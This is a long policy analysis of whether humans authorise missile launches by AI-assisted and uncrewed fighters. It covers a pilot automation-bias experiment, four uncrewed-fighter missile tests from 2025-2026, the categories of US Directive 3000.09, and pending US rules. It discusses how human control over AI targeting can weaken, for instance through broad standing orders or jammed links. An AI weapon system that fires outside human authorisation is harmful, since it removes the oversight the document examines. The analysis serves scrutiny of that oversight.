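The most relevant experiment on how to present such advice comes from civil aviation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 airline pilots choose an airport to divert to in three simulated incidents. Eight pilots had no AI help, and eight got AI recommendations once the incident began. Another eight got no recommendations but, starting in normal flight, saw continuous hints about problems at nearby airports. The last eight got both the recommendations and the hints.

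In one scenario, the AI's top recommendation was Hanover, but the system took no account of heavy traffic there. Zhang and colleagues counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic:

| Help from the AI | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. The airline in the scenario also listed Hanover among its preferred airports, which may have made it more appealing. Even so, the result suggests that experienced professionals can overlook something they would normally consider when a machine gives them a recommendation.

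The agent could show the fighter pilot a likely target as soon as the radar finds it and ask for consent before the shot is due. In the illustrative example, asking at 60 kilometres about a launch at 40 would give the pilot 33 seconds. However, the identification may be weaker at 60 kilometres, and the situation can change before the launch, so the consent should lapse if the track becomes doubtful or another aircraft comes close to the target. Continuous AI hints helped airline pilots most in a medical emergency, where time was very short and several pilots used a plan they had already made. Even so, the airline pilots had far more time than a fighter pilot would. After an engine failure, those with hints decided 99 seconds faster on average than those without AI, and the fighter's whole approach from 60 kilometres would take about that long.

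In their review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that showing people an AI's confidence has repeatedly helped them judge when to rely on it. This works only if the confidence matches the AI's accuracy, and an AI can be confidently wrong. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a worse record because they often make people trust the AI more blindly.

A single confidence figure may also be ambiguous. The Cove's article describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an AI recommends with a confidence of 0.94. In a fighter, that number could mean the chance of a hit or the chance that the target is hostile, and the pilot needs to see the two separately. The pilot also needs to know what the identification is based on. An aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF challenge may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder, as the Tornado did.

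Warnings can also mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some pilots found it hard to ignore a red highlight for a slightly wet runway, even though they considered the runway safe.

The best argument for making "no shot" the default is the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the officer's order both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire. In a fighter, the control that gives consent should do nothing else, and the system should never treat silence as consent. No published experiment seems to have measured how many mistaken shots these rules would prevent. They would not have saved the Tornado, because that crew chose to fire.

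**Offering several options** may not give the pilot a real choice. Zhang and colleagues' system recommended up to three airports, but six of the eight pilots who relied on it without hints took the flawed first one. In the medical emergency, many pilots considered only the first option. A fighter's display could show the options unranked, including holding fire, but reading them would take time that the pilot may not have.

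People rely less blindly on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it, or have to wait for it. Zhang and colleagues note that such measures work but users dislike them. A fighter pilot could make part of the decision early, by marking each track as hostile, friendly or unknown while it is still at long range. The agent could then request shots only at tracks the pilot had marked hostile.

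The Cove's article suggests procedures instead of displays. In one, an operator reads out the AI's recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. In another, a second person must agree to certain strikes. The article offers these as ideas for units to try and reports no test results. A fighter closing at 600 metres per second would get 9 kilometres closer to its target during a 15-second exchange. A second person would help only if they had different information, which the Patriot operators apparently did not have.

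Training may matter as much as any of these measures. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises. For fighter pilots, this could mean adding unannounced false cues to routine exercises so that they get used to refusing. The West Point cadets did better, which fits the idea that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues did not test whether training was the reason.

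## Who gave the order when uncrewed fighters fired missiles?

An uncrewed fighter has nobody aboard to consent to a shot, so consent has to come from someone in another aircraft or on the ground, or from an order given before the fight. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Turkey, Australia and the United States announced that four types of uncrewed fighter had fired radar-guided missiles. Published accounts of only two of the four tests mention an operator who ordered or permitted the shot.

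| Aircraft and date | Target | Source of targeting data | Who authorised the shot | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey), 28 or 29 November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Its own radar, according to its maker | Not stated | Who controlled the aircraft, and from where |
| MQ-28 (Australia), 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | An F/A-18F Super Hornet | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | What the operator checked, and how long it took |
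| YFQ-44A (US), announced 15 July 2026 | Digital | A track fed to its software | An operator | Where the operator was, and what limits the order had |
| YFQ-42A (US), announced 30 November 2026 | Digital | Not stated | Not stated | Everything about the order |

Drones had fired air-to-air missiles before. According to TWZ's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*, an American Predator fired a heat-seeking Stinger at an Iraqi MiG-25 in 2002, before the MiG shot the drone down, and a Reaper destroyed a target drone with a Sidewinder in 2017. Crews flew both types by remote control, so there was little doubt that a person had fired. The newer aircraft can do much more of the work themselves, so outsiders can no longer assume that a person fired.

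### Kizilelma

Kizilelma is a jet-powered uncrewed fighter made by the Turkish company Baykar. In a test off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, it fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish missile broadly similar to the AMRAAM, and hit a jet-powered target drone almost head-on. TWZ and The Aviationist (2025) date the test to 28 November, while Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* gives 29 November.

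Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) credits the aircraft's own Murad radar with detecting and tracking the target. TWZ was less sure, because crewed F-16s were flying alongside and could have supplied the track. They could also have supplied the corrections that the missile needs in flight. The Aviationist (2025) reported before the test that the Gökdoğan can lock on to its target after launch and takes updates by data link from the launching aircraft. Baykar is not a neutral source, but its account is specific and Yaylali's agrees with it, so the radar probably did supply the track.

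The source of the track doesn't show who decided to use it. Baykar describes the radar marking the target and the aircraft firing, but doesn't mention anyone giving permission. Turkish Minute (2025) reports that the company described the aircraft as "independently employing" the missile against a target outside the operator's line of sight. This could mean that no human approved the launch, or that the aircraft used its own radar and missile without help from another aircraft. The mention of an operator fits the second meaning better.

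Many people could have given permission. Five F-16s took part, and the people aboard them included General Ziya Cemal Kadıoğlu, who commands the Turkish air force, and Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman. Baykar describes them as "overseeing" the strike, which might mean they could veto it or were just watching. TWZ asked whether the F-16s, a ground station or both had controlled the drone, but could not find out.

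*Not today, but soon* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, calls it "most unlikely" that Kizilelma fired without human permission. Its reasons are that this was a first test and that both Baykar and the air force would have wanted tight control. It suggests that someone in one of the F-16s probably authorised the shot. This is inference, because the writer had no account of the order either.

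A human probably gave permission to fire. The head of the air force was flying nearby, so the organisers had good reason to keep a person in charge of a live missile. The guess that this person was in the F-16 is weaker, because a ground operator could have done the same job. TWZ points out that controlling such a drone from a crewed fighter would have been a major achievement for Turkey. Baykar announced several other firsts, so it would probably have mentioned this one if it had happened. Baykar wants future Kizilelmas to patrol autonomously, but that plan is not evidence of how this launch was controlled.

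### MQ-28

The Australian test is much better documented. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed fighter that Boeing developed in Australia. On 8 December 2025, over the Woomera range, it destroyed a Phoenix target drone with an AMRAAM. Boeing (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The MQ-28, an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate locations.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, which included overseeing the engagement.
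3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
5. The E-7A authorised the MQ-28 to engage, and it fired.

Early reports did not establish where the track had come from. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs from the trial showed no infrared search sensor on the drone, and suggested that either of the other aircraft might have supplied the data. Boeing said the data came from the Super Hornet. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed that the MQ-28 was working with the E-7A but did not describe the authorisation, so Boeing is the only source for that part of the account. Boeing was advertising the drone's autonomy, so it would have had little reason to invent a human who gave permission.

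The test split a fighter pilot's work among three aircraft. The Super Hornet identified the target, the operator on the E-7A decided to shoot, and the MQ-28 flew into position and launched the missile. This could make mistakes easier to catch, because the operator could check the Super Hornet's track against the E-7A's own powerful radar. Boeing doesn't mention whether the operator did. If the operator looked only at the shared track, both crews were relying on one sensor, and their agreement would be little better evidence than that of the Patriot crews in 2003.

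The operator apparently gave permission late, once the drone had moved into position. The timing was good for the decision, because little could change between approval and launch. It also meant that the link between the two aircraft had to work at the moment of the shot.

Boeing calls the test an "autonomous weapon engagement" but also reports that someone on the E-7A gave permission. "Autonomous" can therefore only describe how the MQ-28 manoeuvred and carried out the launch. Anyone who read only the quoted phrase could easily conclude that the drone had decided to fire.

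### YFQ-44A

Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the two types in the US Air Force's CCA programme, fired the first American shot. The Air Force announced the test on 15 July 2026 without giving its date, but the identifier on an official photograph in its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* begins with 260710, which suggests 10 July.

*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the fullest account of the order, from Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track. An operator then "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and it fired "as instructed". The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data.

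Shushnar's account therefore puts a human decision before the launch. In Boeing's account, the MQ-28 moved into position and then received permission, whereas Shushnar describes a task followed by a launch and mentions no second approval. The YFQ-44A may have chosen the moment to fire by itself after receiving the order, or Shushnar may have left out a final confirmation, since the account is only one sentence long.

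Anduril calls the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike but does not explain whether the operator was out of sight of the aircraft or the aircraft was out of sight of the target. If the operator was beyond the aircraft's horizon, the order had to travel through a relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, which gives an enemy more links to attack. Neither the company nor the Air Force has disclosed where the operator was.

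Accounts also differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls it a live munition, but an Air Force spokesperson described it as inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Both descriptions could be right if the missile had a working motor but no warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". Its radar had no real object to find, so it was presumably following simulated target data. Wilsbach declined to elaborate, citing operational security.

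The shot let engineers compare their digital models with data from a real missile release, as UK Defence Journal explains. It also showed that an operator's order could pass through the aircraft's software and result in a launch. But it was an even easier test of the decision to shoot than the Turkish and Australian firings, which had a real aircraft to find. Here there was nothing to identify, so the operator could not have confused the target with a friendly aircraft.

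### YFQ-42A

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its AMRAAM in November 2026 over the range of Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California, again at a digital target. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that this launch was new because the missile came from a bay inside the aircraft, whereas the YFQ-44A has no bay and launched from under a wing. Carrying missiles inside makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar, which Rogoway considers a possible selling point for an aircraft meant to fly ahead of crewed fighters.

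The doors of an internal bay have to open before a missile can launch, but this doesn't change who decides to fire. The Air Force has disclosed less about that decision than it did in July. Its remark about "operator commands" concerned the earlier inert flights, and neither the service nor General Atomics has published an account of the shot itself comparable to Shushnar's.

It is still most likely that an operator ordered the launch. In July the Air Force stated as a principle for the whole CCA programme that humans decide on weapons release, and it would be odd to abandon this four months later without comment. However, a stated principle is weaker evidence than a description of what happened on the flight.

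More information may come from Emerald Flag, a December 2026 exercise that both aircraft are due to join. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force would not discuss its test plans and promised only "limited details" afterwards.

### What the Air Force promised

The U.S. Air Force's press release on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the next paragraph, General Dale White, who manages critical weapons programmes for the Pentagon, says the tests show that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

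These statements look contradictory, but both are true if the Air Force means that a human decides to shoot and the aircraft carries out the launch. Suppose an operator orders a CCA to attack track 7. Without any more help, the aircraft might then:

- fly into the launch envelope
- choose the moment to fire
- give the missile the target's position and speed
- open the bay doors, if it has any
- release the missile
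- send it corrections in flight.

The aircraft would have carried out the sequence autonomously, against a target a person had picked. The "parameters" could be the track number, an area the aircraft must stay inside, the number of missiles it may use and the time the order expires.

When an ordinary fighter fires an AMRAAM, automated control begins as the missile leaves the aircraft. In White's version, it can begin as soon as the operator gives the order. The difference may be only seconds, but those seconds include the last point at which anyone could still prevent the launch.

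The Air Force's statement is a promise about what CCAs "will not" do, while White describes what they "can" do. An aircraft that can complete the whole sequence after an order could probably also complete it without one if somebody removed the requirement for an order. The promise therefore depends on rules and software settings, which the Air Force could change much faster than it could build a different aircraft.

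White's words would also fit advance authorisation, in which a pilot might permit attacks on any hostile fighter in a certain area and let the aircraft find one. The Air Force could then claim that a human had decided on the release only if setting those parameters counted as the decision. The July test doesn't support this reading, because the operator assigned the aircraft a single target. But a press release isn't a reliable source for a definition, and the Pentagon's binding rules are in its Directive 3000.09.

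The Air Force also says that the operator has command and control of the aircraft "at all times", but this cannot be true once an enemy jams the link. If the link fails before the operator gives an order to fire, the aircraft can hold fire. If it fails after the order but before the launch, a human has made the decision but can no longer withdraw it. The Air Force has not disclosed whether the aircraft would then abandon the attack or go through with it.

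### Orders that cover more time or more targets

Each of the four tests involved one aircraft firing at one target. When an order is for a single shot at a single track and is carried out within seconds, there is little doubt about who decided to fire. There is more doubt when an order stays valid for longer. The figures below show how far an airliner, flying at about 250 metres per second, could travel while each of several invented orders was still valid.

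| Order | Valid for | Distance an airliner flies in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on track 7 now | 10 seconds | 2.5 km |
| Fire on track 7 once it is in range | 2 minutes | 30 km |
| Fire on any hostile aircraft in this area | 20 minutes | 300 km |

An operator who gives the first order can look at everything close enough to be at risk. With the third order, an airliner that was 300 kilometres away when the order was given, and perhaps not on the display, could enter the area before the permission expires. If the software mistook it for an enemy, the operator would have authorised the shot without knowing about the airliner.

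The order to fire on track 7 within two minutes is harder to classify. A person chose the target, so it is much closer to the first order than to the third. But two aircraft can cross paths during those two minutes, and the tracking computer may then label the wrong one "track 7". The target might also turn for home, or somebody might recognise it as friendly. The operator's decision still applies to the launch if the link works and someone is watching for such changes. Otherwise the aircraft is firing on the basis of a judgement that may be out of date.

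**Several targets in one order** cause a different problem. Suppose an operator approves four tracks together, and each identification has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

so there is about an 8% chance that at least one target is not an enemy. Approving the same four tracks one at a time would start with the same odds. But the operator might learn something after the first shot, for instance from a pilot calling on the radio, and could then refuse the rest. With a single order, the operator would have to notice the mistake and call the aircraft back in time.

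Giving one order for four targets also makes it easier to skimp on checking. If the operator had 25 seconds, they would have about six seconds to check each track, and the display could still show a single button to press.

In the December test the MQ-28 carried one missile. If an operator had approved four tracks for it, the operator would have accepted each as a target, but the software would have chosen which one to attack. That is still a long way from letting the aircraft find its own targets.

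A practical criterion for separating these cases is whether the operator, when giving the order, could have pointed to the aircraft that the missile later hit. In the July test the operator could have done so, at least on a screen. An operator who orders an attack on four known tracks could also do so, even though the software then decides which to attack first. An operator who orders an attack on anything hostile in an area could not, because the software picks the target and the human only sets the limits. The criterion does not account for the time that passes after the order, so even an order for a known track needs an expiry, as a pilot's early consent does.

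The Air Force has published no limit on how many targets an order may cover or how long it may last. Broader orders will become more tempting as each operator handles more aircraft. A month before the MQ-28 fired its missile, a Boeing executive told reporters that an E-7A had controlled two real MQ-28s and a simulated third at once, according to TWZ.

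## Does US policy allow a launch without human authorisation?

US policy allows a weapon to select a target and fire at it without a person approving that shot. Someone must authorise the weapon's use beforehand, and senior officials must usually approve the design before the military puts it into service. These rules come from *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds all the US armed services. The Air Force has promised more than the directive requires, saying that only humans will decide on weapons release from its CCAs.

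The 2023 version of the directive bans no category of autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a statement to that effect when the Pentagon issued the directive, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports that claimed otherwise. The Pentagon's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives the purpose as making failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. The directive is mostly about whether a weapon attacks what its commanders intended, rather than whether a person approved each attack.

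### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. The service adds that human judgment does not require manual control and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends fighters to attack hostile aircraft in a certain area for an hour exercises some judgment in this sense, even without having seen any of the targets.

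There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A ship's gun defending against incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can approve the shot, whereas a long-range shot at an aircraft often leaves time for approval. But the standard is hard to enforce, because officials can cite the same phrase whether they want a person to approve every shot or think one order per mission is enough.

Some of the other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. If the US military bought an agent like Centaur, pilots would therefore have to know whether "fire" was advice to them or a command to the aircraft.

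### Three legal categories

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets itself, while an operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
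| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it | Out of the loop |

The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so giving an operator a stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. It defines an operator as a person, so an AI agent cannot fill the role. The category does not depend on whether the weapon flies itself, so a self-flying fighter can be semi-autonomous and a gun fixed to a deck can be autonomous.

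### The senior review

US policy requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

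At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended.

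Flight tests can take place before either review. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An experimental fighter that selected its own target on a test range might not have needed approval from the three officials. The lack of an announced approval is therefore poor evidence about what the military has tested.

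Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks on them
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

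The second and third exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", or equipment. An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review, and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

### An AI that cues a pilot

A US fighter in which an agent cues the pilot to fire would be semi-autonomous. The directive lets software in such a weapon find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise selected targets, and decide when to fire. The operator must keep control of which targets to attack. The fighter would need no senior review unless it also had an autonomous mode.

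The pilot does not have to press the trigger for the weapon to count as semi-autonomous. In a dogfight, the pilot could approve one enemy aircraft in advance and let the agent choose when to fire.

A weapon's category does not depend on how well the pilot chooses a target. The directive requires controls that support "informed and appropriate decisions", and it requires training, but it sets no minimum time for checking a target. A pilot who accepts the agent's suggestion after one second, without thinking, still counts as having selected the target, so under this rule there is still a human in the loop.

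### An uncrewed fighter that fires after one order

An uncrewed fighter's category depends on what the order covers. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft.

| Invented order | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack track 7 | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack the four aircraft in that formation | Semi-autonomous | No |
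| Attack any fighter of this model in the area | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt |
| Attack anything hostile in the area | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt |

The YFQ-44A's July 2026 shot fits the first row, because the operator tasked the aircraft with one target. General White's phrase "within pilot-defined parameters" could fit any row. If the parameters described a class of aircraft, the CCA would be an autonomous weapon even though a pilot had defined them.

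This is close to the practical criterion of whether the operator could have pointed to the aircraft that the missile later hit. It has the same weakness with time, because the directive sets no time limit on an order to attack track 7. The requirement to stay within the operator's intentions helps only if somebody has turned those intentions into limits the software can check, such as "within two minutes". It also doesn't settle what should happen if the enemy jams the link after the order. If the aircraft could still complete the attack within its limits, it could apparently go ahead.

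A smaller difficulty arises if a fifth aircraft joins a formation of four that the operator selected. The software then has to decide whether the fifth belongs to the group, and it might be another enemy or an airliner on a similar heading. The directive does not address this case, but the safest reading is that the order covers only the original four.

### An AI-flown fighter that shoots back with a person aboard

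Suppose an agent is flying a fighter with a passenger aboard, an enemy attacks, and the agent fires back without waiting for permission. Nobody selected the target, so the weapon is autonomous. The exemption for the onboard defence of crewed platforms could spare it the senior review, but only under four conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it
- the target is materiel
- the weapon is defending locally against a time-critical or saturation attack (one that uses many weapons at once)
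- the platform has personnel on board.

The passenger meets the last condition just by being on board. The directive refers to "onboard personnel", so they do not have to be pilots or have any control over the weapon.

The condition about defence is much harder to meet, and it depends on what the agent shoots at.

| Target | Does the exemption fit? |
|---|---|
| An incoming missile | Yes, if an operator can stop the engagement |
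| An uncrewed fighter that has just fired | Arguable |
| A crewed fighter that has just fired | Arguable, but harder to defend |
| An enemy aircraft that has not attacked | Probably not |

The exemption fits best when the agent shoots down an incoming missile. But fighters normally deal with missiles by turning away, jamming them or releasing decoys, so the agent is more likely to shoot at the aircraft that fired. It is doubtful that this would "intercept" the attack, because if both sides have similar missiles, the return shot will usually arrive after the enemy's missile does. Shooting back could stop the enemy from firing again, but would rarely stop the first missile. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the enemy aircraft is part of the attack, and the exemption's wording does not rule this out.

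A crewed enemy fighter is equipment, but destroying it may kill the pilot. The directive does not mention crewed targets and leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. If the word covers any aircraft, the condition does little to protect aircrew, though it still protects people on foot.

The remaining possibility is supervision by an operator, who could be the passenger, someone in another aircraft or someone on the ground. The definition requires a weapon "designed to provide" the ability to intervene, so a stop button in the cockpit might satisfy the wording. In practice the passenger would also need to be conscious and know what the agent was shooting at. The operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a button that gives them one second to react arguably fails the definition.

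The exemption could therefore cover an AI-flown fighter that is carrying a person and defending itself, but it is a poor fit for a long-range shot at another aircraft. Under the directive, anyone who operates an autonomous weapon is expected to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. A passenger who becomes the operator because they have a stop button would take on that duty, even if the agent gives them almost no time to press it.

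Putting a passenger in an AI-flown fighter would give an air force little legal advantage. The separate exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, and it does not use the word "local". It still requires a supervising operator, a materiel target and an operationally deployed vehicle. An uncrewed fighter may therefore have somewhat more freedom to defend itself than a crewed one.

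Both exemptions concern which officials must approve a weapon before the military can use it, and neither gives permission to shoot. Commanders and rules of engagement still determine whether a crew may switch on the autonomous mode on a given day. A fighter that was exempt as a defensive system must receive the senior approval it was exempted from before commanders may use it to hunt enemy aircraft on its own.

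### What it would take to drop the CCA promise

The directive would let the Air Force build an autonomous CCA if the senior officials agreed, but the promise rules this out. The promise was made in a press release, however, and the service could withdraw it in another or stop repeating it. The Air Force may have internal orders with the same restriction, but none is public.

Modifying a semi-autonomous CCA to fire without an order would require both senior reviews, unless the new mode falls under an exemption. Even a software update would need new tests and a legal review. A waiver for urgent need could remove the senior reviews, and the exemption for uncrewed vehicles could cover a CCA that fired only to defend itself.

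Congress would find out about some of these steps. The Congressional Research Service lists laws that require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, to tell them about waivers, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon has 30 days after granting a waiver to explain why it did so, describe the weapon and give the expected duration. It may put details in a classified annex.

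These laws entitle Congress to information but don't give it a veto. Congress could pass a new law or refuse to fund the weapon, but the weapon could already be in use by the time Congress hears of an urgent waiver.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and required a review every year after that. As far as public records show, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December 2026. It may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, and the notice to Congress would not have to be public either. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can examine, and they cannot be sure what a new one will change.

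The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove the human from firing decisions. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable. But the memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. An official could regard the two senior reviews as safeguards worth keeping or as unnecessary barriers.

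The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which points towards supervision. A person on the loop can do both without approving any shot in advance. A revised directive built on this definition could therefore make it easier to field supervised autonomous weapons without contradicting the president's order. This is speculation, because the memorandum contains no instruction about the three legal categories.

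The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the company had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. NSPM-11 directs agencies, with some exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable an AI system the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A supplier would have a hard time requiring in its contract that a human approve every missile launch.

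### The Senate's draft rules

Some senators want to put the rules into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added provisions on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, they would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
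- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central record of failures and near misses.

The records could be the most useful part for AI-flown fighters, because investigators would need them to tell whether the agent or the pilot caused a bad shot. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang points out that the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

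The draft also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But a commander can be responsible for everything a fighter does on a mission without approving a particular shot, or even knowing about it until afterwards. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but contains no comparable ban for conventional missiles.

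Much of the draft follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), though the committee's wording may differ in places. The bill sets out two levels of human judgment. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. A fighter with live missiles would almost certainly be Level 2. The bill bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its levels describe the danger of the weapon and do not specify what a person has to do. It therefore still leaves open whether a person must authorise a launch.

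The bill is stricter than the directive in one respect, because the first review would come before prototyping. It is looser about defence, because its exemption for operator-supervised weapons that intercept urgent attacks omits both the requirement for personnel on board and the words "local defense". In the third case above, the passenger would therefore no longer affect whether the exemption applies. Exempt weapons would also not be subject to the bill's main policy or its testing rules, although the ban on lethal force without human judgment would still apply. The directive excuses exempt weapons only from the senior review.

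A separate exception would cover weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense would have to review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives, which implies that an unmonitored missile launch could be safer than a supervised one. The Secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Current law gives Congress no such say before a weapon is in use.

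Other senators had their own versions. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) on the same day as the Coons-Reed bill. The House committee's shorter version of the defence bill left more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

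None of this was law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. It is unclear whether the rules on autonomous weapons survived the negotiations. In the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the section headings on procurement and research include autonomy for uncrewed vessels but no general rules for autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because the Coons-Reed provisions would amend acquisition law and so could appear elsewhere in the bill.

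### What counts as the weapon

The planned rewrite has also revived an argument about definitions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile that strikes the target, even though the important choices are increasingly made in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many aircraft. It proposes extending the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that only commands other weapons.

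Suppose software on the ground monitors 20 radar tracks and orders a CCA to attack one of them. If officials examine only the CCA, it looks semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the target it is given. The software has no missiles, so they might not treat it as a weapon. Both the CCA and the software could then avoid the senior review, although together they select and attack a target with no person involved.

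Read carefully, the current directive already closes much of this gap. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person, so if software made the selection, the CCA does not qualify as semi-autonomous. The CSIS proposal would still be useful because it would bring the targeting software under review before anyone connected it to an armed aircraft. Its drawback is that it would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a great deal of planning and surveillance software that no one normally regards as a weapon.

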